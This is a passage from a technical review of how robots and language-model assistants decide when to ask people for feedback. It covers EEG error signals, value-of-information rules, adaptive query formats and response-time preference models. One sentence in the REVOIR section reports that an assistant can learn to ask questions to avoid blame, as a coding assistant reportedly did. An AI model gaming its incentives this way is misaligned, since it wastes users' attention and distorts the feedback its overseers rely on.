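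This is probably because the arm returns to the start after each collision. Without a trigger, it uses up labels on the stretch before the obstacle, which it has already learned, and wrong labels can damage what it has learned there. The trigger saves labels for the obstacle.

The learner also uses the confidence score to build a "purified buffer", an extra store of labels that the network agrees with and is confident about. It trains on both this buffer and the full set of labels. The buffer's labels were 80% accurate when the full set was 60% accurate, and 88% accurate when the full set was 70% accurate. Removing the buffer lowered the feedback policy's score by 23% and 40%.

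A filter like this works if the network is right more often than the labels are. Suppose 60 of 100 labels are correct and the network independently predicts correctly 73% of the time. It will agree with about 44 correct labels and 11 wrong ones, so about 80% of the labels the filter keeps are correct. But if the network is right only 40% of the time on some moves, the filter will keep 24 correct labels and 24 wrong ones, and the filtered set will be worse than the original. Like Ji and colleagues' pseudo-labels, the buffer can reinforce a mistake the model already makes.

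Six people then took part. For four of them, brain signals produced a useful feedback policy, with classifier accuracy between 55% and 73%. One of these four policies was poor, but reinforcement learning still reached the best possible performance from it. For the other two, accuracy was about 51% and the method failed.

The comparison with and without the trigger used only scripted labels, whose errors were random, but errors in labels decoded from brain signals can follow a pattern. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports detecting 77% of an agent's moves to a wrong square in a maze game and 72% of its failures to move at all. If a classifier consistently misses one kind of mistake, repeated readings will not correct the error.

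### Saving readings without a trigger

Xu and colleagues also found a way to take 75.56% fewer brain-signal readings. Five people watched an agent learn to cross a maze. Training took an average of 2,070 readings when the researchers took one at every learning step. In the other method, they showed each person 20 complete runs before training, learned a reward function from the person's responses, and then used that function in place of the person. This took 506 readings, and the agent learned faster than with readings throughout. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the viewing time falls from about 52 minutes to 13.

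The saving came from collecting the feedback in advance, and the system had no uncertainty trigger. A search algorithm picked runs that covered much of the maze. If the agent later reached a situation those runs had missed, it could not request another reading, which is where a trigger would be useful.

A learner can also predict the brain's response and stop recording it. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded brain signals from 20 people in a driving simulator as the car ahead braked without warning. They trained a network to predict from the images whether a scene would produce a strong response, which it did with 82% accuracy. They then penalised the automated driver during training for entering such scenes.

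In the braking test, this driver scored 79 out of 100. One trained on 2,000 preference queries, which took about ten hours of human labelling, scored 66. Both scores varied widely across five training runs, with standard deviations of 31 and 39, so the difference may be due to chance. The response in this study also reflects surprise and effort, and a demanding scene isn't always one a driver would want to avoid.

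### Brain signals as a reward at every step

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) of Korea University read brain signals at every step while training a simulated arm to pick up a can and place it among obstacles. They added a reward of 1 − p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the person saw an error, to a sparse reward for success and collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% for the sparse reward alone and 54% for a detailed hand-designed reward. Kim's master's thesis at the same university, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), presents the same experiment, so it is not separate evidence.

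Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used an arm with seven joints and a different formula:

total reward = task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

The weight α sets the influence of the brain signal:

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
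| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight helped, while a high one made the arm too cautious to finish the task. These differences are uncertain because the success rates had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points. But in the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two formulas differ, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but a designer can't simply reuse a value from one task in another.

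Neither system limits its readings to moments when the learner is unsure. The second formula comes closest, since a completely uncertain reading (p = 0.5) leaves the reward unchanged, while a p of 0.9 with α at 0.3 subtracts 0.12. However, the formula discounts a doubtful reading only after the system has taken it. Wang and colleagues' trigger uses the learner's uncertainty about the move, so it can avoid the reading altogether.

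In both studies, the classifier received replayed recordings from the same 12 people, who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the simulated arms, and neither paper explains how the researchers matched a recorded response to what the simulated arm had just done. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from human judgement.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by storing each brain signal with the robot action the person had seen or controlled. The signals came from 21 people and were measurements of blood flow at the front of the brain, taken with near-infrared light (fNIRS). The signal improved learning when it was used to adjust the robot's estimates of each action's long-term value, but made little or no difference when added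 to the reward. The gains shrank as the researchers added noise to the decoded signal, which suggests that the signal caused them.

This system has no trigger either, but one result supports reading brain signals selectively. The signal helped most at the start of training, gave some benefit if introduced when the robot's success rate reached 20%, and gave none if introduced later.

### Is a reading free?

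Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, argue that error responses add no mental load because they occur anyway when a system makes a mistake. Their experiment assumed that these responses were detected perfectly, so it did not test what accurate readings would require. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes recording EEG while people rate the outputs of AI models, and predicts that this would raise the cost only marginally. That is plausible when someone is already at a desk and concentrating on the task, but reading brain signals about a robot in a kitchen or a factory would also require someone to keep their attention on the robot.

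A move can produce an error response only if the person watches it. The trigger shortens the session in simulation because the arm can run quickly through the moves it doesn't need to show. A physical arm can't speed up in the same way, so the person would have to either watch everything or respond to a signal to look up, which would interrupt them much as a question does.

Divided attention also weakens the readings. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 laboratory studies of human-robot collaboration, in which average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. Mental arithmetic reduced the error response in one study, and boredom reduced it in another. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* found that multitasking lowered classification accuracy even though the size and timing of the main peaks did not change.

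Fatigue may be a worse problem. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes an experiment in which fatigue cut the error response to about a quarter of its usual size, and offering money restored it only weakly. *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2015) found a reduced response in people who had taken a one-hour vigilance test. Both findings concern people's own mistakes, and responses to a robot's mistakes may decline differently. If those responses do decline, a classifier calibrated on a rested person will become less accurate during the session, and the learner's confidence score won't reflect this.

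The trigger could also weaken the brain response. These responses tend to be stronger for rare and unexpected events, and in most of the reviewed studies the robot was programmed to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. An arm that slows down only for doubtful moves shows the person a higher proportion of mistakes, and the slowing warns them that a mistake may be coming. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this affected their readings.

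Equipment and calibration add to the effort of reading brain signals. Wang and colleagues used a headset with 64 channels, and each person spent five minutes learning the task and 20 one-minute sessions calibrating the classifier before giving 30 minutes of feedback. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues had to move hair aside and apply gel under each electrode, and still discarded data from nine of 30 people because of poor recordings or excessive movement. In the driving study, Zhuang and colleagues excluded 12 of 32 people, though for motion sickness from the virtual-reality headset and lack of engagement.

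Classifiers calibrated on some people's brain signals work poorly on other people. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded blood-flow signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two video games. Classifiers that distinguished good from bad performance scored 0.44 to 0.54 on people they had not been trained on, where chance was 0.50. Tuning them with 20% of the new person's data raised the scores only to between 0.52 and 0.57. Transfer between tasks looks easier. In Xu and colleagues' study, a classifier trained on one game scored 0.81 on the maze, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself. On that scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

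Calibration also requires labels that show which moves were mistakes. A shortest-path algorithm can supply them for the arm, but no algorithm can compute how someone likes their kitchen arranged. That person would have to label some examples, so a system learning such preferences would need explicit feedback before it could interpret the implicit signal.

Each reading contains little information. If good and bad moves are equally common, a reading with 60% accuracy provides 0.03 bits about the person's judgement, and one with 73% accuracy provides 0.16. A button press that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, about 18 times as much as a reading with 60% accuracy.

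People can't match the EEG classifier's accuracy by pressing keys when an agent moves quickly. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label an agent's moves in a maze by key press. With a move every 1.5 seconds, the workers correctly labelled 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones, even after the researchers removed those who had responded to fewer than half of the moves. At two moves a second, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. The EEG classifier averaged 70% on right moves and 73% on wrong ones, although it was tested on different people, in a laboratory.

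But a robot that slows down when it is unsure also gives the person time to press a button. Wang and colleagues did not compare button presses with brain readings, and presses might well have worked better during the pause. Brain readings have a clearer advantage for people who cannot press a button or speak, and for tasks that keep both hands busy.

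## Robots and assistants that weigh what a question costs

A button press carries far more information than a brain reading but interrupts the person, so a learner that could request either has to weigh the extra information against the interruption. Most of the triggers described so far don't make this comparison and fire when uncertainty passes a threshold, regardless of what the answer would change or how much effort it takes to give. DemPref's penalty and the cooking robot's interruption cost account for effort, but both methods still measure a question's benefit by how much uncertainty it removes.

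### What an answer is worth

Decision theory measures the benefit by the value of information, which is how much better the learner expects to do after hearing an answer than by acting at once. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model assistants:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now − cost of asking

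The assistant asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive one, it acts.

Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.7 that a person wants sauce on the pizza before cheese. The right order is worth 1 and the wrong order 0, and the person's answers are right 90% of the time. If the robot acts now, its expected success is 0.70. If it asks, an answer of "sauce" raises the probability of sauce to 95%, while an answer of "cheese" raises the probability of cheese to 79%. The robot should follow either answer, which gives it an expected success of 0.90. Asking therefore adds 0.20, and is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

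Now suppose the robot's guess is right with probability 0.9. An answer of "cheese" would only make the two orders equally likely, so the robot would keep its guess whatever the person replied. Its overall chance of success would stay at 0.90. The answer therefore has no value, even though it would provide 0.21 bits of mutual information.

Two answers together can be useful even when one alone is not. If two independent answers both favoured cheese, the probability of cheese would rise to 90% and the robot would switch. Asking twice gives an expected success of 0.972, a gain of 0.072. A robot using a rule that considers only one question ahead, as Dong and colleagues' does, would never ask the first question.

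Uncertainty can also be high when no decision depends on it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both orders, but the kitchen has run out of cheese. Its uncertainty is as high as it can be with two hypotheses, so any entropy threshold would trigger a question. The answer cannot change tonight's pizza, so it has no value for that pizza.

The calculation is only as accurate as the robot's beliefs. In the earlier pizza example, two misweighted signals gave the robot 94% confidence when the correct figure was 60%. At 94%, one contrary answer would not change its choice, so it would value the question at zero when the true value is 0.30.

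Dong and colleagues tested the rule with an assistant that asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, where success was worth 1, or a patient's illness, where success was worth 10. In one animal game, the assistant stopped after eight questions with 55% confidence in the right animal, while a 90% confidence threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In one medical case, it reached 90% confidence in the wrong diagnosis at question nine. It kept asking because a mistake mattered more there, and its diagnosis had changed by question 13.

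With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. With accurate beliefs, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, so the model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were indeed poorly calibrated for medical diagnosis.

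### Choosing where to ask and in what form

In reward learning, a robot can choose the form of a question as well as its subject. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, present a method for a robot that already has a reward for its task, such as reaching a goal quickly, but no penalty for breaking things on the way. It learns a reward model of these side effects, with a penalty of 0 for no harm, 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm, and adds that to the task reward. The robot can request feedback in seven formats:

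| Format | What the person does | What the robot records as severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | Rejected actions |
| Annotated approval | Also grades the harm | Only actions graded severe |
| Correction | Steps in with a better action | Every action except the correction |
| Annotated correction | Also grades the harm | Only actions graded severe |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action |
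| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's own choice, if it differs |
| Gaze | Looks at the scene | Actions whose outcomes don't match the average gaze direction |

Gaze is the only implicit signal in the list, and the robot collects it on request, as the robot arm did with brain readings. Most of the formats give the robot inaccurate information. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random and the robot records the other as severely harmful. Gaze can also mislead the robot, since people look at things they want to avoid.

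The robot repeats five steps:

1. It groups situations by their features, such as whether there is a vase and whether the floor has a carpet.
2. It selects situations to ask about, taking more from groups where people's feedback has contradicted its predictions and at least one from every group.
3. It chooses one format and requests feedback on all the selected situations.
4. If the person replies, it retrains the classifier that predicts harm and updates its record of how well that format worked.
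5. It subtracts the format's cost from the feedback budget, and stops when the budget runs out.

Unlike the uncertainty estimates in earlier cases, the second step relies on mistakes that people have already exposed. If the robot is confidently wrong in a group, that group gains weight as soon as one label contradicts the robot, whereas an ensemble whose members all agree would not reveal the error. Taking at least one situation from every group ensures a continued supply of such labels, much like the random checks suggested earlier for language-model training.

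The robot measures the contradiction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the labels people gave (p) with the labels it had predicted (q):

D = sum of p(label) · log(p(label) / q(label)) over the three harm levels

The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), gives an example in which the robot predicted that all four actions in a situation were harmless, and a person then rejected one of them. Simple approval can't show how bad an action is, so the robot labelled the rejected one severe. The labels were then 75% harmless and 25% severe, while the prediction was 100% harmless. The divergence formula gives infinity here because it divides by a predicted probability of zero. A working system has to replace the zero with a small number, and the choice of number changes the result. Using 0.01 for each of the two harmful levels gives a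 divergence of 0.60, while using 0.001 gives 1.17.

This version of the calculation also does not account for which action was harmful. If the robot predicts severe harm from turning left and the person reports it from turning right, the prediction and the report each have one severe action in four, so the divergence is zero.

### How cost and the chance of a reply enter

For the third step, Anand and Saisubramanian give each format f a score and choose the highest:

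score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

ψ is the probability that the person will reply in that format, and C is the effort that replying takes. V is the remaining divergence between the person's labels and the retrained model when the robot last received that format. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely received. In that term, t is the round number, n is the number of replies so far, and ε prevents division by zero.

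In an invented example, asking for approval has a reply probability of 0.9, an effort of 1 and a remaining divergence of 0.5, which gives a first term of 1.8. Asking for a correction has values of 0.6, 3 and 0.1, which give 2.0. After ten rounds, with six approvals and three corrections received, the second terms are 0.62 for approval and 0.88 for correction. The total scores are 2.42 and 2.88, so the robot asks for a correction even though it takes three times the effort. If the person replied to only 40% of correction requests, the correction score would fall to 2.21 and the robot would ask for approval.

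Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain, but V is in the denominator, so formats that leave little divergence score higher. That is sensible if the model has learned from the feedback. However, the divergence is also small when the answers only matched the model's existing predictions, so an uninformative format can score well.

The rule divides by the effort a question takes, whereas the value of information subtracts it. Dividing identifies the format with the best return on effort, but not whether that format is worth requesting at all. In the 2024 version, questions stop only when the budget runs out. The journal version also stops when the divergence over all situations falls below a set threshold. In three simulated tasks, this added condition used less than the full budget of 400 and led to similar penalties.

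Both versions assume that replies are immediate and accurate, and that the chance of a reply never changes. But a person willing to approve actions while sitting down may ignore the same request while carrying a hot pan.

### Results in simulation

The 2024 experiments used four tasks. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated the feedback for the first three and used recorded human play for the Atari game. The table shows the average cost of completing each task, which is mostly the number of moves:

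| Task | Side effect | Robot that ignores side effects | Adaptive querying | Robot that knows the true penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation | Driving over grass, or grass with puddles | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases | Breaking a vase on carpet or a hard floor | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing | Pushing an unwrapped box through a hazard zone | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |
| Atari Freeway | A car hitting the chicken that the player controls | 61,661 | 1,727 | 3,760 |

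Adaptive querying led to side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the other learning methods, which included always choosing the lowest-cost format, always choosing the format most likely to get a reply, and asking about random situations. But its routes were longer. In the vase task, the robot's cost rose by 75%, and it took a longer route than the robot that knew the true penalties. It had probably learned to avoid some harmless actions, as it would if they were wrongly labelled "severe". Freeway is an exception because each collision sends the chicken backwards, so avoiding harm also saves time.

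Of the formats used alone, corrections worked best, but they require someone to watch constantly. Approval needed many more answers and improved a lot when combined with corrections. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections in box pushing but after them in the vase task. This supports choosing formats as learning proceeds, since a designer could not easily know the best order in advance. Anand and Saisubramanian ran these comparisons only in the first three tasks, so the results do not show how much gaze contributed in Freeway.

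### A study with 30 people

The journal version drops gaze and adds a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting fragile objects. Participants first tried four formats and rated how likely they were to respond to each and how much effort it took. These ratings supplied ψ and C. Everyone then trained the robot in four ways:

| Method | Average penalty | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
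|---|---|---|
| Adaptive situations and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Adaptive formats, random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Adaptive situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Choosing both the situations and the formats clearly did better than choosing only one. The advantage over the earlier method, which picks formats by modelling the person's rationality, is less certain because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than the adaptive result's standard error of 1.21.

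The evidence that the adaptive robot saves people effort is weak. Workload differed significantly between only two of the four methods, random situations and the earlier method. Participants also rated the adaptive robot 3.79 out of 7 for how well its formats matched their preferences, slightly below the midpoint. One reason may be that the formats felt much alike, since even demonstration, the most demanding, scored only 2.62 for workload, against 2.11 for approval.

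Effort ratings may hide large differences in time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed crowdworkers as they judged whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds. Picking the most positive of four and labelling it took 6.5, and ranking all four and marking where the positive words ended took 17.3. The researchers then used simulated answers to train a word classifier (not a reward model) to 75% accuracy:

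| Format | Answers needed | Total time at the measured speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking cuts the number of answers by 85% but the time by only 42%, and picking one word takes slightly less time overall than ranking. Ranking is therefore preferable here only if the feedback budget is measured in questions rather than minutes. To account for time, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues choose formats by expected information per second, which favoured ranking ten words at a time in their interface.

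### Asking when progress stalls

A learner can also ask for help without estimating its uncertainty. SPARQ, from *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), monitors a measure of progress such as average reward or distance to the goal. It asks when progress worsens by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided that some budget remains and a waiting period has passed since the last question. The reply is an action for the robot to take, and SPARQ subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each question.

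Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested it on one task, in which a simulated arm learned to pick up a cube over 50,000 steps, with an oracle in place of a person:

| When the robot asks | Success rate | Budget used | Return after the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

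SPARQ asked half as many questions as a learner that asked at every step, but asking at random times took slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and earned a higher return. The researchers attribute this to the task being so simple that a question helps at almost any time, and they credit SPARQ with faster and steadier learning. The budget was also too large to test how well SPARQ rations its questions, since even asking at every step used only about a quarter of it.

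The idea is still useful because a robot can be confident but stuck. If misleading signals have stopped an uncertainty trigger from firing, poor progress could prompt the robot to ask questions again. For reward learning, however, progress has to be measured independently of the reward model, because a robot that has learned the wrong preference will see its predicted reward rise steadily as it gets better at doing the wrong thing. A robot may also stall for reasons that an answer about preferences can't fix, such as a weak grip.

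### Putting a price on attention

Language-model assistants face the same choice when someone gives them an incomplete request. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limit the number of optional questions per task with an interruption budget, and separately measure how much attention the questions demand:

attention cost = sum of (1 + reading effort + avoidability) over every question

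utility = task reward − λ · attention cost

Each question costs one unit, plus up to one unit for reading effort and up to one for avoidability. A language model rates both. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the assistant could look up the answer. The weight λ is how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost.

Eight language models acted as assistants on airline, telecom, retail and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed details only when asked. Without a budget, the assistants averaged a reward of 49.4 out of 100.

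| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Reward lost | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because an assistant that never asks already earns about 35 points. Asking adds around 14, and limiting the assistant to one question halves that gain.

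Whether the loss is acceptable depends on λ. Assistants with no question limit used about 4.4 units of attention per task. The three-question budget saved 1.6 of those units but lost 2.8 points, or about 1.8 points per unit saved. The budget is better for a user who would give up more than about 1.8 points to save a unit of attention.

The number of questions was a poor guide to how much they helped. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Two professional annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and, excluding ties, judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. However, they were reading transcripts and had not been interrupted themselves.

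Some of the remaining waste occurred because the assistant did not keep track of the user's earlier replies. When it checked each proposed question against a record of those replies, attention cost fell by a further 13%, with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same check made the assistant's questions worse.

### Asking first or being corrected later

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule based on the value of information. Under the same budgets, it scored 4.6 points lower than the ordinary assistants did for the same demand on attention. The rule measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the request, but not how much the difference mattered to the task. It approved or replaced most questions, and its estimates of their value did not correlate with the judge's ratings.

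In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) got better results by estimating the task reward itself. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate several things the user might mean and weigh them against the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, scores the best response after each, and asks only if asking is worth more than acting now.

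REVOIR also accounts for the user correcting mistakes afterwards. In the sauce example, suppose the person notices every mistake and a correction, including the wasted work, costs 0.1. Acting at once leads to a correction 30% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.03. Asking first reduces the expected cost to 0.01, so a question is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.02. If a mistake instead ruins the pizza and costs 1, the limit is 0.20 again.

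In one test, a simulated household robot had to cook while respecting preferences such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

The other test used ambiguous factual questions. Methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4 mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In the researchers' comparison on a smaller model, where users could correct the answers, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

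These users were also simulated. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. Penalising questions also matters during training, because an assistant can otherwise learn to ask them to avoid blame, as a coding assistant described later did.

None of these language-model assistants trains a reward model. They use each answer to finish the current task, whereas a reward model would also apply it to later tasks, which changes the answer's value. Suppose an answer about sauce would raise expected success by 0.02 on each pizza, and the penalty for asking is 0.10. The robot shouldn't ask if it is making only one pizza. If the preference will matter for the next 20 pizzas, the answer is worth up to 0.40 and the robot should ask. But if the robot could learn the same preference by watching the first five, the answer helps only with those five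 and is worth 0.10, which is no more than the penalty.

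## Response times recorded with each preference answer

When a learner asks a question, it can also record how long the person takes to choose. Each question then provides both explicit feedback (the choice) and an implicit signal (the time), with no extra effort from the person. People usually decide quickly when they like one option much more than the other, and slowly when the two are close, so the time indicates how strong the preference is, which a single choice does not. None of the methods that use response times includes an uncertainty trigger, although the times could help determine when such a trigger should stop asking questions.

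### What a choice leaves out

Someone who picks A over B may like it slightly more or much more, and the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of a system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. The system can't choose sensibly from only the order in which people rank the outcomes. Knowing how strong preferences are also lets a learner skip questions. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C.

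People choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices contain some information about the strength of their preferences. But this information diminishes as preferences get stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The shop cannot tell from the skips alone which products a customer nearly bought, but a slow skip suggests more interest than an instant one.

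### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists have long modelled such decisions as a build-up of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and changes over time t as

evidence(t) = v · t + random noise

The drift v is how much more the person likes A than B, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A larger a means the person is more cautious and waits for more evidence.

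Code the choice c as +1 for A and −1 for B. The evidence at the moment of decision is then a · c. Since the noise averages zero, the mean evidence at that moment must also equal v times the mean decision time:

a · (mean choice) = v · (mean time), so (mean choice) / (mean time) = v / a

The chance p of choosing A comes from a second property of this process, that exp(−2v · evidence) always averages 1. At the moment of decision, this means that

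p · exp(−2av) + (1 − p) · exp(2av) = 1, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

The mean choice is 2p − 1 = tanh(av), so the mean time is (a/v) · tanh(av). For an exact tie, the mean time is a².

The formula for p is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2av. If v is the reward difference, the rationality coefficient β is 2a, so more cautious people answer more reliably but more slowly. Choices depend only on the product av, so they can't separate caution from strength of preference. Someone with a = 1 and v = 1 picks A 88% of the time, as does someone with a = 2 and v = 0.5. But the first person takes 0.76 units of time on average, and the second 3.05.

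The table shows the case a = 1. The last two columns give the information an average answer provides about v if the learner knows a. With twice the information per answer, the learner needs half as many answers for the same precision.

| Drift v | Chance of the preferred choice | Mean time | Information from the choice alone | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
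| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Between v = 2 and v = 3, the chance of choosing the preferred option rises by only 1.6 percentage points, while the mean response time falls by almost a third. At v = 3, a learner that ignores response times needs about 34 times as many answers as one that uses them, but at a tie it needs no more.

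Li and colleagues used the ratio v/a to speed up a search for a person's favourite option. Within a fixed amount of the person's time, their learner asked about pairs of options, estimated the person's preferences and repeatedly dropped the worst options until one remained. For each pair, it divided the average choice by the average response time, then fitted feature weights to these ratios by linear regression. To test the method, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, and simulated the search on the fitted models. The learner picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times than when it used choices alone.

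The choice-only learner did worse when it was made to favour near ties, a change meant to help because choices are most informative there. Near ties take the longest to answer, and a learner that doesn't yet know the person's preferences can't reliably identify them.

### Pairs that people judge only once

Language-model datasets often contain only one answer to each pair, so choices and times can't be averaged over repeated answers. Dividing each choice by its own time gives the wrong result, because very quick answers count for too much. Suppose a person chooses A, coded as 1, twice, after 0.2 and 0.8 units of time. The average choice divided by the average time is 1/0.5 = 2, but the average of the two separate ratios, 5 and 1.25, is about 3.1.

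Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid the division. They fit a function x that minimises the sum of t · x²/2 − c · x over all the answers. For the two answers above, the sum is x²/2 − 2x, which is lowest at x = 2, the correct ratio. The function can be a reward model, which then shares information between similar pairs.

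Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train one model to predict the mean time for each pair and another to predict the reward difference. The obvious loss, with a = 1, is

(c − r · m)²

where r is the reward difference and m is the predicted mean time. Any error in m then passes straight into r. Their robust loss adds a correction:

(c − (t − m) · r₀ − r · m)²

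Here t is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough estimate of the reward difference, learned from choices alone. Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the time model m wrongly predicts 0.6, the obvious loss gives r = 0.964 / 0.6, or 1.61. With r₀ = 1.8, the robust loss gives (0.964 + 0.118 × 1.8) / 0.6, or 1.96. The remaining error is proportional to the error in m multiplied by the error in r₀, so it is small when both are moderate. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

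Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with a linear reward, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the variance of their estimate grows only polynomially. They tested the method only on simulated choices and response times, including some generated by an existing scoring model for pairs of images. In one experiment with 2,000 pairs and a barrier of 2.5, the robust loss halved the mean squared error in the reward, from 20.2 to 10.1. The reward lost by choosing the wrong option fell by only 18%, since knowing the strength of a preference more precisely often doesn't change which option is best. The obvious loss did nearly as well as the robust loss on that measure.

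### Reading time and distraction

A recorded time includes the time people spend reading or looking at the options before they decide, which psychologists call non-decision time. If this adds 0.5 to every time in the table, the ratios for v = 2 and v = 3 become 0.98 and 1.20, so their order stays the same but the gap shrinks. Li and colleagues found that their method worked about as well when it used total times, but they assumed that each person's non-decision time was the same for every question. That is reasonable for pictures of snacks, but not for chatbot answers. At 240 words a minute, 200 extra words add 50 seconds of reading, so a clear preference between two long answers may look like a near tie between two short ones.

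Sawarni and colleagues state that misjudging non-decision time has only a second-order effect on their estimate, which seems too optimistic. The correction in their loss works when the time model is wrong but the recorded times are right. If every recorded time is 0.118 too long and the time model learns to predict those times, t − m averages zero, the correction disappears and the estimate returns to 1.61.

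Distraction causes larger errors. If someone answers nine questions in 10 seconds each but is interrupted and takes 10 minutes to answer the tenth, their average time rises from 10 to 69 seconds, and the estimated strength falls to about a seventh. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times, mainly to make their proofs work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that times may be unreliable when crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable ones. Eye tracking would make the signal much less convenient to collect. Li and colleagues also raise concerns about privacy and about bias against people who respond slowly, and recommend that businesses get consent before recording times.

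ResponseRank makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of the times, and only within groups where times should be comparable, such as answers from one annotator about texts of similar length. A 10-minute break then moves one answer to the bottom of its group and has no further effect.

Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor with a strength of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking probable. For two comparisons with predicted strengths s₁ (the faster) and s₂, the probability is

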